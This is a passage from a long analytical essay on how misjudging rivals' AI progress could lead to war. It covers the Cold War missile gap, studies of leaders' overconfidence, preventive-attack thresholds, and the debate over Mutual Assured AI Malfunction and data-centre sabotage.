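Fearon also suspects that this kind of disagreement matters more than hidden strength. If secrets about military power often decided the odds, leaders should lower their estimates of their own chances when a rival refuses to back down. He wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of leaders doing this in any international crisis, although they often revised their views of how determined a rival was. His observation weakens the case that secret AI models would be a major cause of war. But it also weakens Fey and Ramsay's objection, because it suggests that leaders rarely learn about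 their own chances the way Alice and Bob do.

A secret AI capability would matter most if it made a large difference to the outcome of a war and the rival did not suspect it. A hidden model that could disable a rival's command network might change pS − pW a great deal, while one that slightly improves logistics would hardly change it. Even if both sides revealed everything about their AI, they could still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Fearon shows that two states can agree exactly on who would win and still go to war because one has underestimated how much the other will endure.

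The model is also of little use for explaining or predicting a particular crisis. If war depends on what leaders do not know about each other, outsiders will usually not know it either. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that explaining an individual war is then like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The model can predict at most that wars will be more common where states are hiding larger differences in strength and expect to lose little by fighting.

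## Evidence from past rivalries, statistics and experiments

Bargaining theory explains how misjudging a rival's strength could lead to war, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers have to show both that states misjudge each other's power and that these errors cause wars. There is plenty of evidence for the errors, but it is much harder to show that they cause wars, because most misjudgments do not end in fighting and few records reveal what leaders believed beforehand.

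### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would soon have. The Soviet Union first successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957, and American analysts soon counted at least four and possibly six firings, according to the State Department's copy of a *National Intelligence Estimate*. In October, a rocket of the same family launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts knew the Soviet Union could build the missile but had to guess how many it would build.

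CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) contains a 1968 paper by Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, that lists the main forecasts.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in operation at the time |

The February 1960 forecast was between about six and 20 times too high, and later revisions lowered even the September 1961 figure. The forecast of 500 counts missiles instead of launchers, so it is not quite comparable with the others. Analysts switched to counting launchers in late 1959 because launchers mattered more militarily, according to an internal CIA history (1975).

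Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, described the difficulty in a February 1961 briefing note. American analysts could monitor Soviet test flights, so they had a fairly good idea of the missile's range, accuracy and warhead, but their evidence on production and deployment was fragmentary. Kent wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt the threat was too important for them to stay silent.

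CIA records show that analysts did not take the lack of evidence for Soviet missile sites as a sign that there were none, since they could not watch most of the country. They also expected Soviet leaders to build quickly because an early lead would be so valuable. Analysts later concluded that Moscow had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its clumsy first ICBMs and concentrate on a better model. They had largely understood the technology but misjudged what the Soviet leadership would do with it.

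The agencies shared their evidence, and the CIA consulted 40 outside experts in 1958 and 1959, but this did not correct the mistake. The Air Force often argued for higher launcher estimates and the Army for lower ones. British analysts used very similar raw intelligence and made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, but did relatively badly on shorter-range missiles. The two countries' analysts had started from different assumptions, so sharing secrets would not necessarily have made their estimates agree.

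Satellite photographs eventually settled whether the missile gap existed. The American CORONA satellites first succeeded in August 1960. According to the National Security Archive, reconnaissance satellites could locate launch sites and show the number and type of launchers there. In January 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who firmly believed in the gap, examined the pictures themselves. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* says that the Soviet launchers were large and would have been easy to spot, but the two men found none. Day's *Of myths and missiles* adds that the first mission only narrowed the uncertainty. A satellite mission in late 1961 definitively proved that no ICBMs were hidden across unexplored Siberia, but the CIA had already cut its estimate by then.

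CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the "gap" was a comparison between this mistaken forecast and the number of ICBMs the United States then planned to build. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both struggled to make policy in response to it. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960, and in 1961 he sped up work on the submarine-launched Polaris missile and the land-based Minuteman. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. It is hard to say how much of the build-up the error caused, because the build-up continued long after the photographs had exposed the error.

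The missile gap shows that a well-funded intelligence service can be wrong for years, by a factor of about ten, about its rival's most important weapon. But it is a poor test of whether mutual optimism causes war, because the Americans overrated their rival and the Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had. Overrating a rival is dangerous mainly because it may tempt a government to attack before the rival grows stronger. American analysts expected Moscow to have its best opportunity in mid-1961, yet no president attacked. However, nuclear war would have been so destructive that even a large disagreement about the odds would have left room for a settlement.

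Arming can also make a later war more likely. In Paul Diehl's 1983 data on 86 disputes, war followed three of the 13 that took place during an arms race and nine of the other 73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1997, Susan Sample tried several data sets and definitions of an arms race and found a clearer link overall. In one of her comparisons of disputes between major states, war followed 14 of the 53 with an arms race (26 per cent) and 17 of the 204 without one (8 per cent). These figures do not show that weapons cause wars, because states that expect to fight have good reason to arm first.

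### Expectations of a quick victory

A bad forecast preceded Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Moscow seems to have expected to take Kyiv quickly, but its forces withdrew from around the city after about five weeks, and the war lasted for years. Western experts made the same mistake with no reason to flatter the Russian president, so the mistake did not require an irrational leader or fearful advisers.

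Russia's leaders plausibly would not have invaded, or would have pursued smaller aims, if they had foreseen the war they got. But they might still have thought the possible gains worth a long war. Historians do not yet have the Russian records that could settle the question.

Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, sees the invasion of Ukraine as part of a longer pattern. He argues that wars often begin when an aggressor comes to believe it can win quickly and fairly easily, often because it thinks it has acquired a new technology before its adversary. Germany's railways and arms industry encouraged it to believe in 1914 that it could defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. American leaders expected helicopters and bombing to beat the Viet Cong, and hoped in 2003 that precision weapons would make the war in Iraq easy.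 O'Hanlon suggests that Putin may have been counting on a repeat of the swift seizure of Crimea in 2014, which would make Ukraine a case of misplaced confidence more than faith in new technology.

O'Hanlon thinks AI may be especially likely to inspire such theories because it speeds up fighting and could seem to offer a quick way to eliminate an enemy's leaders. He warns that a partial advantage in AI will not make victory easy or predictable. The war in Iran fits his warning, since the supreme leader's death on the first day did not end the fighting.

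This evidence is limited because all the examples are wars. If leaders expected an easy victory before 80 per cent of wars, but also during 80 per cent of crises that ended peacefully, their optimism would not help predict which crises become wars. Brookings acknowledges that rapid victories sometimes happen, but a list of mostly failures cannot show how often the optimists are right.

Studying only wars can also make leaders look more overconfident than they are. Suppose three leaders each have an even chance of winning a war, and estimate it at 30, 50 and 70 per cent. Their average estimate is correct. If only the leader who says 70 per cent attacks, a historian who studies only wars will find an aggressor who was too optimistic by 20 percentage points. That leader's error did cause the war, but it does not show that leaders in general are overconfident.

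There is some evidence of optimism on both sides in July 1914. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, notes that Russia's general mobilisation, which was certain to trigger a European war, delighted both its French allies and its German enemies. But this delight is an imperfect measure of how they rated their chances, because German leaders also wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, and the mobilisation helped with that.

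### What the statistics can measure

Statistical studies can include the crises that ended peacefully, but they need a numerical measure of each state's power. Political scientists usually use the capability ratio, which compares two states on an index of population, industry and military resources. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force.

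Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to combine the same data in a different way. The resulting score predicted dispute outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio. The ratio's data therefore contained useful information, and much of the fault lay in the formula that combined them. The same could be true of data on chips, models and test scores. But analysts of military AI have almost no past disputes from which to learn a better formula, whereas Carroll and Kenkel had many.

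The new score also changed a finding about the causes of conflict. An earlier study had related the chance of conflict to how power and benefits are divided between two states. Carroll and Kenkel repeated it with their score and found, contrary to the original result, that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits less from the existing arrangement is much stronger. In 18 other studies, the new score usually fitted the data better than the old ratio. If scholars can draw the wrong conclusion from decades of records because they measured power badly, governments could make the same mistake with AI.

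None of this shows that leaders misjudged their chances. A government knows far more about its own army than an index contains, so its forecasts may have been much better than those based on the capability ratio. The sample is also skewed toward disputes whose outcomes are hard to predict, because states with an obvious mismatch in strength may settle without threatening each other.

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) used secret alliances to test whether hidden strength causes conflict. A state with a secret ally knows it is stronger than its rival thinks, and historians can identify many of these alliances because the treaties later became public. Bas and Schub found support for the view that the resulting optimism makes conflict more likely.

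This is among the most direct statistical evidence for the theory. A secret ally is a reasonable stand-in for a secret AI model, since each adds strength that the rival leaves out of its estimate. But the data show only what a government could have known, not what it believed. It may have doubted that its ally would fight, or its rival's spies may have read the treaty. Governments also tend to seek secret allies when they expect trouble, which could explain some of the link between alliances and conflict.

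Other work by Schub, described in Chicago Policy Review, suggests that a different kind of uncertainty may restrain states. It finds that war is unlikely when states are evenly matched and neither can be sure of the result, whereas scholars long thought this uncertainty made them more inclined to fight. The two findings are compatible, since uncertainty that both governments share need not prevent a settlement.

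Statistics may be of limited use here. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that uncertainty turns crises into wars. If so, researchers may learn to predict crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which ones lead to war. The theory therefore predicts weak statistical results, which makes it harder to disprove.

### Overconfidence in games and among officials

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask people what they expect before the outcome is known. In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues had 200 volunteers play the leaders of fictitious countries in a computer game. Diamonds had been found along a disputed border, and players could trade, negotiate or go to war, according to The Decision Lab's *Overconfidence*. Players also predicted how well they would do.

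Players who launched unprovoked attacks had expected, on average, to finish about 60th out of 200, compared with about 75th for those who avoided war. The average rank has to be about 100, so even the peaceful players were overconfident. The players who expected the highest ranks also tended to do worst.

The experiment links confidence to attacks but does not prove that one causes the other, because the researchers did not assign people to be confident. An aggressive person might be both surer of winning and quicker to attack. A volunteer also has little to lose in a computer game, and a head of government has advisers, opponents at home and weeks or months to think.

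Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed people much more like those who advise on war. In over 60,000 judgments, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

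Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each answer by the square of its error, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a true statement a 75 per cent chance scores 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by saying 50 per cent every time. The statements they thought more likely tended to be true more often, but they scored badly because they were too sure of their answers.

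Another result from the survey resembles mutual optimism. Half the officials might estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State, while the other half estimated the chance that the Islamic State had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110 per cent, because people tended to favour whichever claim they were shown.

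Suppose officials in two rival states judged their own side's chances of victory with the same bias. Their estimates would also add up to 1.10, a disagreement of 0.10 in the bargaining model. A peaceful settlement would still be possible if the two sides' combined costs of war were at least 0.10 of the prize. This bias alone would therefore rarely prevent one, but it would narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, even without a secret AI model. National pride could make the bias larger, since the survey did not ask officials about their own side winning.

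The officials were answering a survey in a classroom, and Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition, not of real decisions. People also tend to look more overconfident when the questions are hard. Studies of actual intelligence work give a more mixed picture:

- 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East were underconfident.
- 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation were very overconfident at first, but became better over time.
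- 99 American forecasts on various subjects were overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others.

Careful analysis can evidently correct some of the bias, but leaders sometimes act without it. Friedman notes that the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. The survey included no Chinese officials, so it is unknown whether Beijing's advisers share the bias.

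Officials randomly assigned to spend about two minutes reading how earlier participants had gone wrong were less overconfident. Their average score was 0.274 (lower is better), compared with 0.291 for those who read nothing, mostly because they gave less extreme answers. They would still have scored better by answering 50 per cent to everything, and a single survey could not show whether the improvement lasts.

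### Private information in the laboratory

Two governments can disagree about who would win even if neither is overconfident. In the rationalist theory, they disagree because of private information. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, added and removed private information in bargaining games played for money. The experiments also tested the commitment problem, in which a player who will become stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit that strength later.

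In Quek's experiment, the commitment problem made conflict much more frequent, while private information made no significant difference. Quek also examined Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War to see whether the result about commitment held in a real case, and concluded that it did.

This is evidence against treating hidden AI capability as the main danger, and for worrying more about shifts in power. But the result on private information applies to games in which power was already shifting. The shift may have caused so much conflict that private information could not increase it much further. A difference that is not statistically significant can also be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

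The players risked a few dollars, not lives, but this weakens the test less than it might seem to, because the theory depends on the relative size of the payoffs. A more serious limitation is that players in a laboratory know the rules. Two governments may disagree about how much AI matters in battle at all, and a game in which everyone knows the odds for a strong and a weak player leaves out that disagreement.

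### The missing AI case

No published study appears to have identified a war that began because a state misjudged a rival's AI. Recent research on AI and war is largely qualitative. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, from August 2026, draws on earlier literature and historical cases, and its probability ratings express confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size. American leaders may have overrated what AI could achieve in Iran, but nobody has shown that they would have stayed out of the war without it. It was also clear which side had the better AI.

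The absence of any war caused by misjudged AI gaps is only weak reassurance. If such misjudgments had a 2 per cent chance of causing a war each year, there would still be a 92 per cent chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. Similarly, no proxy war during the Cold War grew into a war between the great powers, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked, not to low risk.

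Researchers might not recognise a war caused by misjudging an AI gap if it happened. They would need to know what each government thought of the other's AI, how it used that estimate to judge its chances, and whether it would have settled if the estimate had been right. Governments keep such records secret for a long time. The CIA did not release Stoertz's 1968 paper on the missile gap until 2005.

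## Preventive attack under uncertainty about a rival's progress

A war can also begin when two governments agree about who would win today. If one of them expects to be much weaker in a few years, it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance. This is a preventive attack, and Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, considers it the path to conflict most closely tied to the AGI race. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, in which a state tries to strike first because it believes its enemy is about to attack. A pre-emptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not.

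### Why the rising state cannot promise restraint

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would reduce each state's payoff by 0.10. A would win a war today with probability 0.6. B is about to finish an AI system that will cut A's chance to 0.2, and both governments know it. A fifth of the prize's value comes before the system is ready and the rest afterwards.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If it waits, B can give it at most all of the early value, 0.20. In a later war, A would win 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 on average, and B would concede at most another 0.10 to avoid its own losses. Waiting therefore gives A at most 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.46, which is less than 0.50, so A attacks.

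War now leaves B with 0.30 on average, so both sides would prefer any deal that gave A between 0.50 and 0.70 in total to war. B could promise A 0.55, but it would have to deliver more than half of that after it had become strong, when it could break its promise. Fearon's 1995 article treats this commitment problem as a separate cause of war from private information. Neither government in the example has a secret or has made a mistake, so better intelligence would not prevent the war.

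A slower shift might let A and B avoid war. If 60 per cent of the prize's value came before B's system was ready, B could give A the 0.50 that A expects from a war while A was still strong enough to demand it. A sudden jump in AI capability is therefore more dangerous than a gradual rise of the same size.

### What would make leaders attack

Real governments do not know how large the shift will be, or whether it will happen. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for judging when such fears could lead to war. The final version, published by RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has four main variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

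1. What kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect.
2. How well the different ways of preventing it would work.
3. What those ways would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because teaching leaders how powerful AI could become prepares them for it but may also make them more willing to attack.

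Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war to be low, though higher if a state was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to prevent one. This differs from the usual expectation that a desperate laggard would be the one to attack. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows the technology works and has the stronger forces for now, while a laggard would have to attack a powerful rival based on a forecast.

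If the United States reached AGI first, it would be the more likely attacker. Some American analysts already want the government to study preventive attacks. Jacob Stokes's CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI* recommends that the government consider espionage, cyber attacks and military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first, and work out what intelligence would justify them. Stokes acknowledges that strikes on Chinese data centres could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing the data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

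RAND has seen a similar effect of beliefs in its exercises on how the American government might respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. The participants were discussing a scenario rather than making real decisions, and an aggressive response need not mean an attack. But they all faced the same scenario, and they disagreed because they had different ideas of what AGI was.

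### When most warnings are false

A government that fears a rival's breakthrough has to act on signs, such as a surge in chip purchases or a sudden silence from leading researchers. If, for example, 50 of 1,000 rival projects were near a decisive advantage, and a warning sign appeared in 80 per cent of those 50 and 10 per cent of the others, there would be 40 true warnings and 95 false ones. The chance that a given warning was true would be 40 in 135, or about 30 per cent.

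The government should attack only if

q > c / (s × L)

- q is the chance that the danger is real.
- c is the cost of attacking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.
- s is the chance that the attack works.
- L is the loss the government expects if the rival succeeds.

Suppose 70 per cent of warnings are false, so a government that receives one faces a 30 per cent chance of danger. If an attack would mean a loss of 20 and works half the time, and defeat would mean a loss of 100, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 40 per cent, so the government ignores the warning. If defeat would mean a loss of 150, the threshold falls to about 27 per cent and the government attacks.

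The evidence about the rival is the same in both cases. The government's view of the stakes decides whether it attacks, and with AGI that view is mostly a guess. The cost and effectiveness of an attack also change the threshold:

| Type of attack | Threshold if defeat costs 100 | Threshold if defeat costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 20, works half the time | 40% | 27% |
| Costs 40, works half the time | 80% | 53% |
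| Costs 20, works one time in three | 60% | 40% |
| Costs 2, works one time in ten | 20% | 13% |

The last row could represent a covert cyber attack. Such an attack would usually fail, but the government would lose so little by trying that it would launch one after any warning, even at the lower stakes. Mueller makes the more general point that a defender cannot deter an attacker only by lowering its chance of success if the attacker would lose almost nothing by trying.

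Better intelligence can make an attack more likely. Suppose analysts cut the rate of false alarms from 10 per cent to 5. The chance that a project is dangerous, given a warning, is then 46 per cent, which is above both thresholds in the first row. At the lower stakes, a government that would have ignored every warning now attacks after each one, and more than half of its targets are still harmless. Without any warning signs to go on, it would know only that 5 per cent of projects are dangerous, and would leave its rival alone unless the loss from defeat exceeded 800.

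The 5 per cent is the least supported number in the example. Nobody has watched a state approach a decisive advantage in AI, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how common such projects are. If the true figure were 2 per cent, the same warning would mean a 14 per cent chance of danger, and if it were 10 per cent, a 47 per cent chance. Two agencies that agreed on all the evidence could therefore give a president opposite advice because they started from different estimates.

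The government can also wait for a second sign. If that sign is independent of the first and equally reliable, the chance of danger rises to 77 per cent if it appears and falls to 9 per cent if it does not. At the higher stakes, the expected loss is about 42 from attacking at once, 44 from never attacking and 33 from waiting and attacking only if the second sign appears, assuming the delay does not spoil the attack. Waiting remains the best option if a delayed attack would still work at least about one time in four. Below that, attacking on the first warning has the lowest expected loss, so leaders who think the rival could finish within weeks have much less reason to check their information.

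### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some analysts think this readiness to attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state considering an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and should therefore hold back. They argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

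Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's project before it is finished, unlike the similarly named mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because the threatened loss is the project itself.

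A state would start with limited measures and escalate only if the rival carried on:

1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it covertly.
3. Attack it openly through computer networks.
4. Strike its data centres with missiles or other weapons.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to become overwhelming, and also a likely way to lose control of the resulting AI. They believe sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable firms.

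Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives some support to the view that rivalry leads to sabotage by default. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two countries' economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. These results follow from the payoffs Root assigns, which may not match the actual preferences of Washington and Beijing.

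### Can a rival see the red line?

MAIM requires each state to notice when the other gets close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, thinks this is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge, for four reasons:

1. **The usual signs are poor guides.** Chips, compute and data centres do not reveal new algorithms, as the surprise over DeepSeek-R1 showed.
2. **Progress may come in bursts.** A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals had a clear picture.
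3. **Development is spread out.** At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, some at several sites, and a spy service would have to watch them all.
4. **Watching can itself cause a crisis.** A spy who gets close enough to judge a project's progress is also close enough to steal from it, and the victim cannot tell which the spy came for.

Arnold adds that a state that fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress, perhaps through false information designed by AI. Its rival would know this and discount reassuring evidence. In the worst case, even if neither side has made a breakthrough, each expects the other to attack if it believes one is near, and concludes that it had better attack first.

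In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI development, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Under these conditions, the state making the threat must have clearly communicated a red line that it can monitor, and its rival must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing that line. The threatening state must also appear both able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival's leaders must weigh the two when deciding what to do.

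MIRI considers the red line for an attack the largest problem. A model that writes software well is also useful for AI research, so developers can approach full automation in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. By the time thousands of AIs are doing research, very little time may remain to act. Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that inspections and the threat of sabotage depend on each other. A state would need a credible threat of sabotage to make its rival accept inspectors, and would need the inspectors to know when to carry out the threat.

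Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has brought down the American power grid.

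The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas an AI developer could automate its research inside a building that looks the same as before. Hendrycks and Khoja also distinguish fully autonomous recursion from research in which AI merely assists people, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that the line between them is blurred. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not measure precisely how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably find it even harder to judge when AI had gone from assisting researchers to working autonomously.

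Hendrycks and Khoja's stronger reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of the race whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that without agreed steps and regular talks, frightened states would attack in a less orderly way. This fairly answers critics who blame MAIM for the dangers. But agreed steps cannot prevent the false alarms in the earlier example, and a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may find it harder to ignore a doubtful warning.

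### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of attack would stop a determined rival, even if everyone could see the red line. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), they point out that a state would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed in an attack, so it may as well continue.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 20 times what the project costs, and a sabotaged project is worth nothing. A state that cares only about the average result will go ahead unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. A lower chance of successful sabotage might deter more cautious leaders. MIRI accepts that risk aversion could help MAIM, but doubts that sabotage could come close to 95 per cent reliability.

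One example of sabotaging a rival's programme is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be harder to sabotage because they are spread among many operators and come in several designs, and a developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides slowed down without stopping. These games are weak evidence about real attacks because they reflect what their designers think sabotage can do.

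If covert sabotage only delays a project, a state that wants to stop it has to threaten something worse. MIRI expects this to push MAIM from deterrence by denial, in which the attacker makes the project fail, towards deterrence by punishment, in which it threatens wider harm. Deterrence by punishment is usually less stable and more likely to escalate.

A later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the most forceful version of the threat is not credible either. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

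Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with RAND partly about how many targets matter. Destroying a whole AI industry might require hundreds of strikes, but Hendrycks and Khoja are considering only a few very large data centres where a leading project trains its models. If the project can move to other sites, RAND is closer to the truth. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This shows that a state already at war will attack such buildings, but it is weak evidence of whether a government would start a war to destroy them.

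Delay may also be worth more than MIRI allows. If sabotage set the leading American project back by six months, roughly China's lag on public tests, China could catch up without winning any battle. But the American developer would still have its researchers and most of its methods, so it could regain its lead. China would need to repeat the sabotage, and each attempt would give American investigators another chance to trace it.

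Hendrycks and Khoja think that even if the threat does not stop every project, it could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods or make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. If the rival fortified its project and refused all talks, others would learn something about its intentions. These modest aims make the proposal easier to defend, but judging intentions this way also gives others a reason to treat a state's attempts to protect its own data centres as a sign of aggression.

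### Vulnerable or well protected?

One of the clearest disagreements between Hendrycks and the RAND researchers is over whether data centres should be easy to destroy. MAIM depends on data centres being vulnerable, because a state can reassure its rivals by leaving them able to stop its AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want data centres built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation.

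Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets them first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. Its name refers to riding out an attack, as nuclear forces had to be able to do during the Cold War. A state has less reason to attack if it can survive being second, and is a less tempting target if its industry can survive an attack.

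In the false-alarm example, resilience to a rival's AI lowers L, and resilient data centres lower s. If an attack works one time in three instead of one in two, the government that attacked at the higher stakes would hold back, because its threshold for attacking rises from 27 to 40 per cent. Burdette and Demelash likewise suggest dispersing and hardening data centres and building spares, so that progress does not depend on a few sites.

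Protection is slow and expensive, though, and a rival might attack before it is finished. Mueller notes that a defender has to protect laboratories, chip factories, power lines, software and people, while an attacker can choose whichever is weakest. He accepts that a state cannot fully protect itself and also reassure a rival by staying vulnerable. But he expects most protective measures to cause less alarm than new weapons would, because a spare data centre gives a state little extra power to attack.

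Threats of revenge might not deter sabotage. If the United States responded by destroying an equal part of China's AI industry, a Chinese government that was losing the race might accept the exchange because it valued the damage to the United States more than its own loss. A threat of much larger punishment would deter better but be harder to believe if the attack were small or deniable. Some attackers might also expect never to be caught.

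### Is a slow race safer than a fast one?

Sarah Kreps, in her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, argues that faster AGI development might be safer because it could shorten the period of uncertainty about rivals' progress. She thinks the main danger lies in the long interval before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is or how it would use what it has. Similar doubts about nuclear weapons accompanied repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962. In her view, once AGI existed, rivals could use it to simulate how a crisis might unfold, and might come to share some expectations about which actions would lead to war.

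Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher writing in the same collection, thinks the danger is that AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, whereas nuclear rivals took years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and the hotlines and military talks that went with them. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might then feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, although by Mueller's definitions it would be preventive.

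Brundage also argues that developers in a hurry take less care. Companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. Brundage forecast that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. The acceleration that METR found in 2026 fits Brundage's forecast better than Kreps's assumption.

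Brundage and Kreps differ less than their conclusions suggest, because Kreps's case for speed assumes that governments and rival companies can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She accepts that if development were both fragmented and secret, it could produce a patchwork of unpredictable systems that made matters worse. In late 2026 American developers were moving at the kind of speed Brundage fears and keeping their strongest models out of public view, so rivals lacked the visibility that Kreps assumes.

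Her argument also addresses only one of the two causes of preventive war, misunderstanding. A faster race leaves less time for misunderstanding, but it makes the shift in power more abrupt, which worsens the other cause, the commitment problem. A government that knew exactly how quickly it was falling behind might still attack. The case for speed is therefore weaker the better leaders understand the rival they fear.

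### Why leaders might hold back

Mueller separates two steps between a fear of falling behind and an attack. AI first has to give leaders a motive to use force, and they then have to conclude that force would solve their problem with consequences they could accept. Much writing on AI and war concentrates on the first step, but the second may stop most leaders, particularly in a confrontation between nuclear powers, where a failed strike could do far more harm than losing the race.

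Both steps depend on what leaders believe, whether or not it is true. In 1941 Japan's leaders started a disastrous war because peace on the available terms seemed worse. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they faced a decisive defeat in AI.

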